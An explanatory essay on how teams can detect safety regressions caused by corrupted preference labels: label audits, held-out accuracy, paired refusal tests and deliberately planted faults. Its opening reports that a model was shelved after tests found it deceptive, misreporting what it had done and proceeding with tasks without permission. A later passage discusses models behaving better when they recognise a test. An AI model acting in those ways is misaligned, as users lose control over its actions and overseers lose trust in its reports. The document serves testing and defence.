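In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, the tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

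OpenAI scrapped the release of a model that was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks on its own, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the original Wall Street Journal report. A team that looked only at those abilities would have had every reason to release it. The alignment tests caught the problem, which is good evidence against the view that safety regressions generally go unnoticed. The case isn't evidence of faulty labels, though. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too easily, which can arise even when labels are accurate.

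How a team runs its alignment tests also matters. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two open models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful from none to all. He then tested whether the models sought extra resources for themselves, accepted being stopped or modified, and refused harmful requests. In a preliminary run with seven such measures, some individual measures moved but the overall score did not.

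One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers matched those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share of its training data passed three quarters, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as that share rose. A team that tested only the default setting could have approved the model, and a customer who turned reasoning off to save money would then have seen the worse behaviour. Kaplan used supervised fine-tuning on two small models, so it is unclear whether corrupted preferences would have the same effect.

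A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Kaplan found no sign of this, since the questions that looked most like tests showed as much change as the others, but he couldn't rule it out.

### Checks for a corrupted preference run

The easiest check is held-out preference accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs kept out of training that the trained model, or the reward model, ranks in the same order as the label. If a model normally ranks 75% of pairs correctly and a script reverses every training label, the accuracy should fall to around 25%. But if the same script also reversed the held-out labels, the accuracy will still be 75% and the team will miss the error. The held-out labels therefore need to come from a separate source, such as a few hundred pairs that staff have labelled by hand.

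Held-out accuracy is also an average, so it would barely fall if the script reversed only the safety pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for each kind of prompt would reveal the reversal. Even then, a model that ranks answers well can still write bad ones, as Xu and colleagues found on HH_Golden.

In a label audit, a trusted auditor relabels a sample of pairs without seeing the original labels. The auditor has to choose the sample with the likely fault in mind. Suppose the auditor normally disagrees with 25 labels in 100. If safety pairs make up 5% of the data and all their labels are reversed, a random sample of 100 pairs will contain about five of them, and the expected number of disagreements will rise only from 25 to 27.5. In a sample of 100 safety pairs, it will rise from 25 to 75.

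The auditor's own judgement needs checking too. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, two of the researchers picked the best of four texts in 100 sampled cases for each of two tasks. They agreed with each other 61 to 62% of the time and with the hired labelers 38 to 44% of the time. Random choices would have agreed 25% of the time. Low agreement between experts and labelers can mean careless labelers, a hard task or both, so a team needs to know how often its experts agree with each other before it can interpret that rate.

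An audit has to happen early to be useful. OpenAI's contractor in that project mixed questions with known answers into the labelers' work and removed those who did badly. But the labels went into training almost immediately, so some bad ones influenced the reward model before the contractor identified who had written them. The researchers recommend collecting labels in batches, which leaves time to check each batch before training on it.

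A label audit would not have found the 2019 sign reversal, because the fault was in the code. An audit is also unlikely to catch accurately recorded preferences for the wrong thing, such as the Chatbot Arena votes, unless the auditor judges safety separately. It could also miss sycophancy that spreads through harmless-looking text, as in Blank and colleagues' experiment.

A paired refusal test measures the model's behaviour directly, so it can detect a fault wherever it began. The team gives the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained model the same harmful prompts and counts the changes in each direction. If, on 200 prompts, 24 refusals become unsafe answers and 4 unsafe answers become refusals, the net loss is 20 refusals, or about 3.8 standard errors by the formula above. The team should also run the test on harmless prompts and report the two results separately. *FlipGuard* describes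 a failure that harmless prompts can reveal. When asked for the toughest questions in the world, the SFT model listed some, but the preference-trained model avoided answering.

The SFT checkpoint is a misleading baseline if preference training was supposed to teach the model to refuse, because flipped labels may only prevent an improvement over it, as they did with Pythia-2.8B. Comparing the new model with an earlier preference-trained one would reveal this failure. The test also covers only the conditions the team includes, so it should vary the system prompt and, for models that can reason, run with reasoning both on and off. Even a thorough refusal test would probably have missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o.

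A team can check what its tests detect by causing a fault on purpose. It would train a small model four times with the usual code: once with clean labels, once with 30% of the labels flipped at random, once with every label reversed, and once with only the refusal pairs reversed. If the test suite gives similar results for all four models, it would probably miss these faults in a real run. Kaplan used harmful medical advice in a similar way, to learn how strong a change had to be before he could detect it with his questions.

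The trial needs a second clean run with a different random seed to show how much scores vary when nothing is wrong. If two clean runs differ by as much as the 13 points that separated two papers' results for Pythia-2.8B, the team can learn very little from a 10-point change after flipping labels.

A small model may also react differently from the one the team plans to release. An older or weaker model may not reliably refuse requests in the first place, as with Pythia, and a larger one may need more bad labels before its behaviour changes. The trial also covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. OpenAI could have reversed all its refusal labels in such a test, seen its safety scores fall as expected, and still had no test for flattery.
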